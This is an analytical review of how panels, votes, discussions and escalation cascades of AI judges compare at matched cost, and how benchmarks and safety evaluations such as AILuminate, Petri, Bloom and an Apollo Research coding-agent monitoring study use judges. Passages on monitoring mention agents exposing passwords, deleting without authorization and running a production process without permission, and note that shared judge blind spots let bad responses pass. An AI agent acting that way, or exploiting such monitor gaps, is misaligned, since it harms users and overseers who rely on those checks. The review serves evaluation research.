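*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges of whether solutions were right or wrong. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing final answers. Every setting covered 64,824 judgments in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

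| Design | Best accuracy | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 89.55% | 1 |
| Majority vote of three | 89.61% | 3 |
| Discussion among three | 87.04% | up to 18 |

The vote's lead is about 39 judgments out of 64,824. This vote was also the best of ten possible votes among the five strongest judges, and the worst scored 88.82%. Laddha and colleagues estimate that the vote costs three times as much as the single judge. That is probably too low, because Phi-4, the best single judge, wrote at most ten tokens per verdict, while Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, another judge in the winning vote, always reasons first and could write up to 8,192.

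The discussion's score is low partly because the best discussion used three copies of Qwen 3 4B, a weaker judge than Phi-4. Qwen 3 4B was right 87.81% of the time on its own, and discussion lowered that by 0.77 points. Discussions between different models lowered accuracy more, and the best of them scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

For some tasks, letting one judge reason for longer improved accuracy much more than adding judges at matched cost. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% with ten tokens to 94.6% with up to 8,192. But on mathematics, eight of the 13 judges tested both ways did better when they gave a short verdict, perhaps because they only had to compare a number with the reference answer.

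### A cheap panel that beat an expensive judge

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) got much better value from a panel. Their judges had to find the wrong steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. The main benchmark, Hard2Verify, has 200 solutions, in which people marked about 780 steps as wrong. Judges were scored by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps they flag and the share of right steps they do not flag.

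The panel was three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which listed errors independently. In the cheaper version, a fourth call read the solution and all three lists and wrote a final list. In the other version, the three judges discussed their findings under a moderator that saw only their conversation.

| Design | Calls | Tokens (millions) | Cost for 200 solutions | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
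| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 200 | 4.2 | $79.13 | 73.7 |
| Three gpt-oss judges, merged lists | 800 | 14.3 | $6.50 | 80.3 |
| Three gpt-oss judges, discussion | 2,173 | 31.9 | $12.35 | 82.3 |

The saving comes entirely from the model's lower price. At Opus prices, the discussion's tokens would have cost about $481, six times as much as the single Opus judge. Discussion also cost nearly twice as much as merging the lists, and added only two points of accuracy.

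GPT-5.4 was a stronger single judge than Opus. It scored 83.9, slightly above both versions of the panel, and 85.3 with the benchmark's own simpler prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the panel as far cheaper than GPT-5.4 too, but they leave that model out of their cost table.

### Why the two results differ

How much extra judges help depends on the task. When judges search for errors, their findings can add up. Suppose three judges each independently catch half of the wrong steps. Together they catch 87.5%, but a majority vote on each step still catches only 50%. Combining their findings also combines their false alarms, so if each judge flags 5% of right steps, the three together flag 14%. Wang and colleagues found that keeping every error any judge listed achieved most of the panel's gain and beat discussion in two of six panels. A majority vote scored roughly 9 to 26 points below discussion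 because the judges seldom flagged the same steps. In SLMJury, each judge returned one verdict on the whole solution, so the panel could correct a judge's mistake only by outvoting it, and the strongest judges had most of their mistakes in common.

The price gap between models also differed. Opus cost 33 times as much as gpt-oss per input token and 40 times as much per output token, so many extra gpt-oss calls could fit within the price of one Opus call. SLMJury compared small open models with one another, and its best single judge was already a member of the winning panel, so adding two more judges could only raise the cost.

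Finally, a panel can add less when the baseline is strong. When GPT-5.4 joined four other models, their discussion scored 84.4, half a point more than GPT-5.4 alone. Without GPT-5.4, the other four scored 81.7, eight points above their best member. But three copies of gpt-oss beat the best of their individual runs by 13 points, so a weak baseline does not fully explain the cheap panel's success. On a second benchmark, DeltaBench, the panel beat its best run by 5.8 points and led Opus by only 61.5 to 58.4.

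### Votes, roles and size on the same evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* comes closer to a matched-cost test. Every procedure used the same prepared evidence to classify 300 claims as supported, refuted, disputed or undecidable on that evidence. The researchers tested three ways of using extra computation: a larger judge, five runs of the small judge with the evidence reordered, and a procedure with separate roles.

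In the role-based procedure, two models quote evidence for or against the claim. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing how the model that quoted it interpreted it. A program checks the quotations and derives the verdict, or abstains if no finding remains.

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
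| Qwen 3.5 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Separate roles, all 9B | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, overruled when the roles reach a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote and the combination of judge and roles each gained about three percentage points and used roughly five times the tokens. The 95% interval for the vote's gain runs from 0.3 to 6.7 points, and the interval for the combination starts at zero. The roles left a record of quotations that a person could inspect, but the study did not test whether those quotations justified the verdicts.

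On its own, the role-based procedure abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the 9B judge had got right. The larger judge had a similar problem, finding the evidence insufficient for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller judge, but it was right somewhat more often when it did decide. This is weak evidence against larger judges in general, because the researchers developed the prompt on the 9B model and switched off reasoning for all the models.

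The vote was the slowest procedure, even though its five calls were independent and could in theory have run in parallel. Everything ran on one machine, with two claims in progress at a time, which prevented that speedup.

### Nine samples or a nine-call discussion

The largest matched test concerns models that answer questions. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had three copies of a model discuss each question for three rounds, which takes nine calls. They compared this with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table averages the results over 23 open models.

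| Task | One answer | Discussion, nine calls | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common sense is statistically significant. Nine independent answers achieve the same gains as discussion, which a comparison with a single answer would not have shown. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, so the extra tokens came from re-reading. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat, so a developer who wants a discussion could stop after one exchange and avoid most of the re-reading.

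Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that had made discussion look worse. Some transcripts had grown too long for the models to read in full, and no error message appeared. Before they corrected this, discussion trailed the vote by 1.8 points. Researchers who do not check for this fault may wrongly attribute its effects to discussion.

Two lessons apply directly to judging. A discussion should be compared with a vote that uses the same number of calls, and re-reading the discussion's transcript costs money. The token penalty may be smaller for judges, since each call in a panel also reads a long item. The accuracy result is less certain to apply. Repeated sampling may improve accuracy less in judging than in answering questions, because it cannot remove a judge's systematic errors. The experiment also did not test a design with assigned advocates and a separate arbiter.

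None of the tests in this section compares two assigned advocates and an arbiter with a panel at matched cost. The closest is the test in which Elasky and colleagues found that debate did better than two independent advisers, but their critic was free to agree with the answer.

Matched tests of other multi-model designs have had mixed results. The fact-checking study cites one in which a single call did as well as or better than five such designs under the same limit on reasoning tokens. In another, discussion scored 1.3 points higher than repeated sampling, a difference within the margin of error.

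### Running one judge several times

The simplest way to spend more on judging is to run the same judge several times, but this usually helps only a little. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that a majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than the average single run. Switching off random sampling also made the judge's verdicts repeatable, but it lowered accuracy. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Voting over three rounds raised its correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgment 50 times, puts the point of diminishing returns at about 20 runs.

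On legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that a vote over three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a point. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on every item, so voting could not have changed its result. Varying the conditions between calls raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points on 30 test items but lowered it for two models on 93 others. For one model, it also raised the cost of a three-call decision from 0.9 to 2 cents.

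A developer can estimate the possible gain before paying for more runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two calls per item on a labelled sample already limit what voting can achieve. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. If a judge is right on an item with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), assuming two possible verdicts. A vote of three changes accuracy on that item by

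p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is never more than half as large. So if two runs differ on 6% of items, a vote of three can gain at most three points, and a vote of any size at most six. With only two possible verdicts, the developer can measure this disagreement without labels. Voting may still lower accuracy if the judge is usually wrong on the items where its verdicts vary.

### More judges or more items

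When the aim is to compare two systems, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows why adding test items eventually stops helping. In a simplified form of its model, the error variance of a system's score is

a / items + b / judges + c / (items × judges)

Here *a* measures how much the systems' relative standing varies between items, *b* measures how much it varies between judges, and *c* measures the remaining noise. Self-preference contributes to *b* because each judge may favour a different system. Adding items does not change the term with *b*.

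Suppose *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* is 0.01 on a ten-point scale, and the developer can afford 1,000 calls per system. The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. With one judge scoring 1,000 items, that difference is 0.30 points, and unlimited items would lower it only to 0.28. Five judges scoring 200 items each also use 1,000 calls, but lower it to 0.25. As with any panel, the scores would still reflect any preference that all five judges share.

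*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to find such numbers for a particular task. The developer runs a pilot with several prompts, models and repeated runs, estimates how much variance each contributes, and calculates how reliable larger combinations would be. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares adding repeats with adding items at a fixed budget. Adding items reduces the variance from differences between items, whereas adding repeats reduces only part of the noise from the calls.

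Repeated calls are more useful when each item's score matters. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give more calls to the items whose scores vary most. Suppose a developer has ten calls for two items whose scores have variances of 4 and 1. Splitting the calls evenly gives averages with variances of 0.8 and 0.2, while giving eight calls to the first item and two to the second brings both variances to 0.5. In their tests, the method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to achieve the same worst-case error. Because it treats the judge's long-run average as the true score, it reduces random error but not bias.

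*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. If every judge's scores are correct on average, a judge at half the price is better value unless its scores have more than twice the variance. This comparison ignores consistent bias, so it would make a cheap, biased judge look like better value than it is.

### Paying for a second opinion only when needed

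Escalation uses an expensive judge only on items where a cheap judge has low confidence. If the cheap judge costs c per item, the expensive one costs C, and the developer escalates a share e of the items, the average cost per item is c + eC. The method depends on the cheap judge having low confidence on the items it gets wrong.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the best-known early version, started with Mistral 7B and passed items to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when the previous judge was unsure. If GPT-4 was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. To estimate confidence, the researchers could prompt a judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measure how far the answers agreed. They used about 500 human labels to set the confidence thresholds so that the verdicts would reach a chosen level of agreement with people in at least 90%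 of repeated trials.

On Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 80% agreement with people, the cascade agreed with them on 80.2% of the items it judged, at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 agreed on 77.8%, but it judged every item, while the cascade left out 22.4%. People also disagreed with one another more on the omitted items than on the judged ones, so the cascade was partly leaving out questions without a clear answer.

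Higher targets reduced the savings. At a target of 85%, the cascade with one prompt per judge cost 65.5% as much as GPT-4 and judged 60.9% of the items. Five prompts per judge raised that share to 63.2% and the cost to 2.85 times that of a single GPT-4 call. Jung and colleagues count this as a saving of about 40% because they compare it with five calls to GPT-4.

The price gap is far wider with recent models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, the model that returns probabilities without writing text, as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The share of cost was higher than the share of pairs escalated, probably because the difficult pairs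 took GPT-6 more tokens than average.

On two new sets of harder questions, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The system escalated 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and saved only a quarter of the cost. The researchers set the escalation thresholds with 100 labels per set, using a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the measured value. In their simulations with about 100 labels, using the cautious estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

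GPT-6 was an expensive model to compare against, but not the most accurate one. On a larger pool of 4,850 judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price, so switching to Sol might have achieved nearly as much as escalation. Jev's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and a developer would especially want a second opinion in those cases.

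Rao and Callison-Burch found that escalation saves money but adds little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to another inexpensive judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Passing them to more expensive models from the same companies gained at most 1.7. A cascade can beat its second judge only on items it does not escalate, where the first judge is right and the second would have been wrong. There were few such items because the judges shared many errors.

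A developer can apply the same idea to discussion. In one procedure that Bilgin and colleagues tested, a judge scored the participants' arguments only if their first answers differed. If three independent judges disagreed on 20% of items and only those items went to a seven-call debate, the average would be 4.4 calls per item, compared with ten if every item went through both designs.

When a design escalates items to people, human labour makes up most of the cost. Saha and colleagues use $5 per human judgment and 1 cent per model judgment as an example. At those prices, one judge on 10,000 items costs $100, and having people review the 1,000 least certain items adds $5,000. Eight more judges would cost another $800. They would pay for themselves if using their disagreements to identify doubtful items saved 160 human reviews without letting more errors through.

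## Multi-judge designs in published benchmarks and safety evaluations

Anyone who publishes a leaderboard or a safety grade has to choose a judging design and defend it. These choices show which designs evaluators find practical, but they are weak evidence of which designs are reliable, because cost, simplicity and the appearance of fairness also influence them.

### Averaged judges in the FACTS benchmarks

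FACTS Grounding, the first of Google's FACTS benchmarks for factual accuracy, appeared in December 2024. It tests whether a language model can answer a request using only a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2024) used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge failed any answer that contained an unsupported claim, and the leaderboard averaged the three pass rates. Because the leaderboard also ranked the judge models, the panel was meant to limit the effect of a judge favoring its own answers.

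The same judges disqualified answers that were accurate but too vague to be useful, but only when all three agreed. This lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%. The effect may have been so small because the judges missed most ineligible answers. On 450 labelled answers, they individually missed 63% to 81% of the ineligible ones, if the "positive" class in the published results means "ineligible", as seems likely. A rule that requires unanimity must miss at least as many as the most lenient judge does.

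Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's scores separately. GPT-4o was by far the strictest. On the private prompts, it passed 62.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, while Gemini passed 80.1%. They also report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, though this could partly reflect better answers.

The separate scores allow a rough correction for self-preference. Three models were both judges and contestants on two sets of prompts. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each model's average score, all three still rated their own answers slightly higher than expected on both sets. If all three judges had the same self-preference, it would be about two points, and averaging their scores would reduce the advantage to about 0.7 points.

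A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all three judges and added three benchmarks. The last column of the table gives macro-F1, which counts errors on good and bad answers equally.

| Benchmark | Judges | Rule | Macro-F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean | 69.7 to 71.5 for each judge |
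| Grounding, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | Mean | 65.3 and 65.2 |
| Parametric (facts from memory) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, run three times | Mean | No figure given |
| Search (questions that need a web search) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Single verdict | No figure given |
| Multimodal (questions about images) | One judge, not named | Two verdicts, both required | 72.3 and 78.2 |

The new grounding judges score lower than the old ones in this table, but the test sets differ. On the 2025 set, the three old judges scored only 53.2 to 59.7 with the earlier prompt. Their 2024 scores were higher partly because Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts for each judge on the same labelled answers used to score it. Newer models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

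The published rates imply that people found 252 of the 320 answers in the 2025 set fully supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly passed 35 of the other 68 answers and wrongly failed 42 of the supported ones. GPT-5 wrongly passed 22 and wrongly failed 69. The two judges' average pass rate is therefore 70.3%, compared with 78.8% for people.

At these error rates, a true difference of ten points between two models would shrink to 3.6 points on the leaderboard. However, the rates cannot be the same for every model unless an unusually large number of answers from OpenAI's o3 were disqualified. o3 scored 36.2%, but at these rates even a model with no supported answers would score 42%.

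In the 2025 version, Google and OpenAI models each have a judge from their own family, while Anthropic and xAI models have none. If the new judges favoured their own families by two points, averaging the judges' scores would reduce that advantage to one point, which is small compared with the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But Cheng and colleagues report only averaged grounding scores, so outsiders cannot repeat the correction that was possible with the 2024 data.

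Google considered a panel of judges for the Parametric benchmark but kept a single judge for simplicity. Cheng and colleagues compared three runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the rankings were the same. This fits the matched-cost tests, where a vote added almost nothing when judges only had to compare an answer with a reference. However, the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and scores could have differed slightly without changing the rankings.

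### A confidential ensemble in AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, uses a panel of AI models to grade chatbots' safety. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025), several models then judge whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard. Some are open models trained for this task, and others are general models with special prompts. Three people labelled each response in the training data, and the majority decided the label.

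MLCommons keeps the judges' identities and the combining rule secret because a developer who knew them could run the same ensemble as a filter on its own chatbot and get a perfect score without making the chatbot equally safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how correlated the judges' errors are or checking whether any judge favours its own developer's products. Ghosh and colleagues' description of the ensemble does not compare it with its individual judges.

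They do say they chose the combining rule to miss as few unsafe responses as possible and to give repeatable results, and that they accept many false alarms as a result. They report that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, large enough for a chatbot's margin of error to span more than one grade.

Most grades depend on a chatbot's violation rate divided by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect grades substantially less because they affect both rates. But division does not cancel an error that adds to both rates. Suppose the ensemble catches 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1%.

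| Chatbot's true violation rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5, Very Good | 0.76, Good |
| 1% | 1.0, Good | 1.0, Good |
| 3% | 3.0, Poor | 1.97, Fair |

False alarms move every ratio closer to 1, so in this example the safer chatbot loses a grade and the more dangerous one gains one. Even a perfectly safe chatbot, if judged by an ensemble with these error rates, would miss the top grade, Excellent, which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 responses in 12,000.

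MLCommons has kept the same evaluator and grading logic in a draft benchmark that measures how much a chatbot's safety declines under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. If the ensemble raises more false alarms on responses to jailbreaks than on responses to ordinary prompts, the benchmark will overstate the decline.

### One judge for each transcript in Petri and Bloom

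Safety researchers also test how models behave in long simulated conversations, usually with a single judge. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. In Petri, a model called the "auditor" plays the users and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the finished transcript. The auditor only probes the model under test and never reviews the judge.

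The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy and awareness of being tested. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and cites specific messages in a written justification. Because one judge gives all the scores, a misreading of the conversation can affect all of them, so they are not equivalent to scores from a panel.

In Petri, humans do the second level of review. The tool shows researchers the most concerning transcripts, and Anthropic recommends reading transcripts carefully alongside the scores, which it calls very provisional. Like an audit of only failed answers, this review misses errors in the other direction, where the judge scored a concerning transcript too low, unless researchers also read some low-scoring transcripts.

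Both developers and governments use Petri. Anthropic has included it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. The user still chooses the judge, so the judge may not be independent.

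Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. It generates many scenarios, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. In the published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 judged 16 models from several developers, and a score of 7 or more counted as an instance of the behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts themselves and compared 11 candidate judges against those labels. Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86.

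With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they acknowledge probably helped those two models. A single correlation over mixed transcripts cannot show whether Opus 4.1 is more lenient towards other Claude models, which had the lowest rates of misbehaviour overall. Judges from other companies would help check this.

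A panel would not necessarily have agreed better with the labels. Anthropic published the correlations between the judges as well as with people. Sonnet 4.5 had the second-highest correlation with the labels, 0.747, and its correlation with Opus 4.1 was 0.852. Averaging the two judges' rankings would therefore have given a correlation with people of

(0.856 + 0.747) / √(2 + 2 × 0.852) ≈ 0.83

which is slightly lower than Opus 4.1 achieved alone.

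Bloom includes a "meta-judge" that receives the judge's scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole set of tests. It does not audit individual verdicts, and if the judge overlooked a lie in one conversation, the meta-judge would have little chance of noticing. Gupta and colleagues tested it on a different task, rating how varied the scenarios were, and its ratings closely followed the variety they had set.

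They also tested the whole system by instructing models to show ten quirks, such as flattery. They hid the instructions from the judge and compared the results with those of the same models without instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model did it about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong, deliberate differences.

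### A published comparison with single judges

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the most detailed comparison from an organization that runs such evaluations. Sixteen judges rated 2,904 records of coding agents at work on a scale from 1 (no problem) to 10 (catastrophe). A model had inserted failures into the records, such as exposed passwords or unauthorized deletions.

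The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. The best trio added GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and reached 0.92, at $0.89 per record instead of $0.42. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error of any single judge, at 0.90 points, compared with 0.82 for the best trio. There were 560 possible trios of the sixteen judges, and Apollo Research cautions that it selected the best ones on the same data it used to measure the gains, which makes those gains an upper limit.

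The reference ratings are a bigger problem because they came from several models that scored, reviewed and corrected one another's work. A panel may match them better simply because it is also a blend of models. Apollo Research adjusted this process until it matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of 100 cases. This agreement makes the ratings more credible, but 100 cases are too few to confirm a difference of 0.02 in correlation.

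Adding a call to a different model was almost always better than running the same model twice. The best combinations always mixed developers, because Claude models' errors were highly correlated with one another, as were those of the two larger GPT models. The effect of model family was much weaker in Kohli's sentence tasks, so its size seems to depend on the task.

Two examples from Apollo Research show that averaging judges' scores can reduce one judge's error but cannot correct an underestimate that all the judges share. In the first, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated this 1, 3 and 7, for a mean of 3.7, and the reference score was 2. In the second, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production process without permission. The same judges gave 6, 5 and 7, for a mean of 6, and the reference score was 8. With an alert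 threshold of 7, the average would avoid GPT-5.5's false alarm in the first case but suppress its correct alarm in the second.

### Aggregation rules in common tools

Developers can set up a panel with existing software. The panel in Microsoft's *Grader* sends an agent's work to several models at once and combines their results using the mean (the default), median, minimum or majority vote. CVS Health's *Panel of LLM Judges*, part of the UQLM library, offers the mean, median, minimum and maximum. Both tools return every judge's score alongside the combined result. These rules all treat the judges as equally reliable, unlike the statistical models that estimate a weight for each judge.

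In Microsoft's example, three judges score an answer 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. If the passing mark were 0.7, the answer would pass under the mean, median and majority rules but fail under the minimum rule. The software also reports a disagreement of 0.2, which matches the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

If a judge times out or sends an unreadable reply, Microsoft's tool records the failure and combines the remaining scores, so the panel's standard can change from item to item. If the judge that gave 0.6 had failed to reply, the minimum would have risen to 0.8 and the answer would have passed. A developer who uses the minimum as a safety check should rerun any judge that failed before accepting a pass.

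### Disagreement as a trigger for human review

GOVLLM, an open-source system for monitoring deployed chatbots, uses AI judges to score responses against regulatory criteria such as data protection and human oversight (Dussert, 2026, *Who judges the judges?*). If the variance of the judges' scores for a response exceeds a threshold, the system sends the response to a person instead of averaging the scores. The reasoning is that judges may disagree because the rules are unclear for that case.

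Dussert leaves the rule's validation to future work, and the rule could rarely apply in the live system as described. In production, only one judge scores each criterion, so there is no second score that could differ from the first. Several judges score the same response only in a separate comparison mode.

Dussert tested four small models on yes-or-no questions about 49 labelled cases, and their agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Changing the order of the questions lowered the best judge's agreement by about 11 points, so some disagreement between judges would reflect prompt design rather than unclear law. With a plain true-or-false format, the models also tended to call responses compliant despite violations. If all the judges share this tendency, they can unanimously approve a bad response, and the rule will not send it to a person.

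GOVLLM can also assign each criterion to the judge that agreed best with the labels. That choice is based on only nine or ten cases per criterion, with four questions each, so a lead of several points could easily be due to chance. The same work also includes a safeguard that needs no labels or second model. It looks for contradictions, such as a judge answering "compliant" while its stated reason describes something missing, but it cannot catch a wrong verdict when the stated reason is also wrong but consistent with it.

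### Common and rare designs

The most common arrangement in these evaluations is a single judge with some checking by people. FACTS Grounding and AILuminate use independent panels, where a judge's developer may also have a product in the ranking. Models rarely audit individual verdicts. The closest case is Apollo Research's reference ratings, for which models reviewed and corrected earlier scores.

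None of these evaluations or tools assigns advocates to opposite sides. This is a small sample, so other public evaluations may do so, but advocacy has clearly not become standard in the way averaging has. This may be partly because an average is easy to explain to a developer who disputes a score, whereas a debate adds two more models whose skill at arguing could affect the result.

The organizations could make their panels much easier to assess by publishing how well the combined scores match the labels, next to the best single judge's result. Google already has both judges' verdicts on 320 labelled answers, and Anthropic has 11 judges' scores for 40 labelled transcripts, so neither would need new model calls. MLCommons could publish the same comparison for its ensemble without naming its members, which would not reveal enough for a developer to copy the ensemble.
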